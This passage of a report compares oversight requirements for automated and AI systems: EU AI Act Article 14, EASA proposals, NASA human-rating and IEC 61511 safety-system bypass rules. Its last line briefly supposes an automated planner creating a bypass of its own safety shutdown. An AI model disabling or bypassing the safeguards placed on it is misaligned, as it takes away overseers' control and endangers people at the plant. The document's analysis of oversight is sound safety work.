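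Pilots may disregard an advisory because they trust their eyes. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has warned that some crews could read their manuals as permission to do so when they can see other traffic. They may be looking at the wrong aircraft, particularly at night. Another remedy is to automate more of the response. Airbus describes a function that uses the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews follow advisories.

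Teams that use automated planners need a similar order of priority. If a runtime guard stops a rover when a controller has commanded it to continue, the team should already have decided whether the guard or the command prevails, and everyone who can send a command should know that decision.

### What law and standards now require

Regulators approach oversight differently, as four sets of requirements show. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. EASA is drafting AI rules for aviation. NASA's human-rating requirements (NPR 8705.2C, issued in 2017) apply to spacecraft that carry people. IEC 61511, an international standard whose second edition dates from 2016, covers automatic safety systems in process plants. The table shows whether each requires a person who can intervene, a limit that equipment enforces, or evidence that the arrangement works.

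| | Stage | Person | Enforced limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes | No | No set test of the overseer |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposals | Yes, but may be remote or absent at the highest level of automation | Left mainly to other safety rules | Yes |
| NASA human-rating | In use for crewed spacecraft | Yes | Yes, in some cases | Yes, including tests with people |
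| IEC 61511 | Standard, often treated as good practice | Only where the plant relies on an operator's response | Yes | Yes |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. This awareness requirement is modest, given the evidence that experts and trained staff are also prone to the bias.

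The Act does not generally require a person to sign off on a system's decisions. The exception within Article 14 is remote biometric identification, where normally two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A planner for a power network could therefore operate under management by exception and still comply, if someone could monitor it properly and stop it. Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of faults that the overseer must catch.

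None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components of electricity, gas and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The second group would probably include a treatment planner that counts as a medical device.

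**Aviation.** Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 of the Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. In November 2025, EASA responded by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 account of its work lists the first proposal but not the second.

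EASA (2026) states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how the applicant has handled alerts, training and overrides. It also suggests that they ask for test results from unusual conditions and a plan for detecting worse performance after the system enters service. This advice is much closer than Article 14 to a request for proof that a reviewer can do the job.

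EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the software. A tool may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. This exemption might apply to a flight planner if a separate constraint checker tests every route. The checker would then need strong evidence of its own, and because verification must be full, the exemption would not cover hazards the checker doesn't test for.

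In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its last planned concept paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August. The draft covers advanced automation where the human user is remote or absent. In aircraft where nobody is in a position to intervene, most of the protection will have to come from enforced limits and testing before flight.

NASA requires that the crew of a spacecraft be able to override automation manually, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except while the rocket is climbing through the atmosphere, if the structural and thermal margins are so small that manual control would bring no benefit. The case for an override is weak where almost any departure would destroy the vehicle, and the same distinction separates a stall from a load limit.

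The spacecraft must also survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, and the launch system must start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. NASA also requires developers to test displays and controls with human users, and pilots must rate the spacecraft's handling as satisfactory on a standard scale. These requirements don't cover Perseverance, which carries no crew.

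**Process plants.** IEC 61511 emphasizes enforced limits the most. A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them, while a safety instrumented system shuts equipment down if conditions approach a dangerous limit. The standard requires the two systems to be independent enough that a fault in the control system can't disable the safety system. For example, a shared pressure sensor could give both systems a false reading, so engineers would have to justify sharing it or install another.

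The standard also sets numerical targets. A safety function at its second level of integrity must fail on no more than one demand in 100. If a reactor's pressure gets out of control once in ten years and the shutdown fails on one demand in 200, dangerous overpressure should occur about once in 2,000 years. Engineers must test the equipment at planned intervals and compare its actual failure and demand rates with the rates they assumed.

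Maintenance staff still sometimes need to bypass a shutdown, for example to replace a sensor while the plant is running. If they bypassed this one for 10% of the year, and the plant had no other protection during those times, dangerous overpressure would occur about once in 96 years. Even a bypass for 1% of the year, less than four days, would shorten the interval to about 670 years. IEC 61511 therefore requires plants to authorise and log bypasses, and to provide other protection if the plant keeps running during a bypass. An automated planner should not be able to create a bypass itself.
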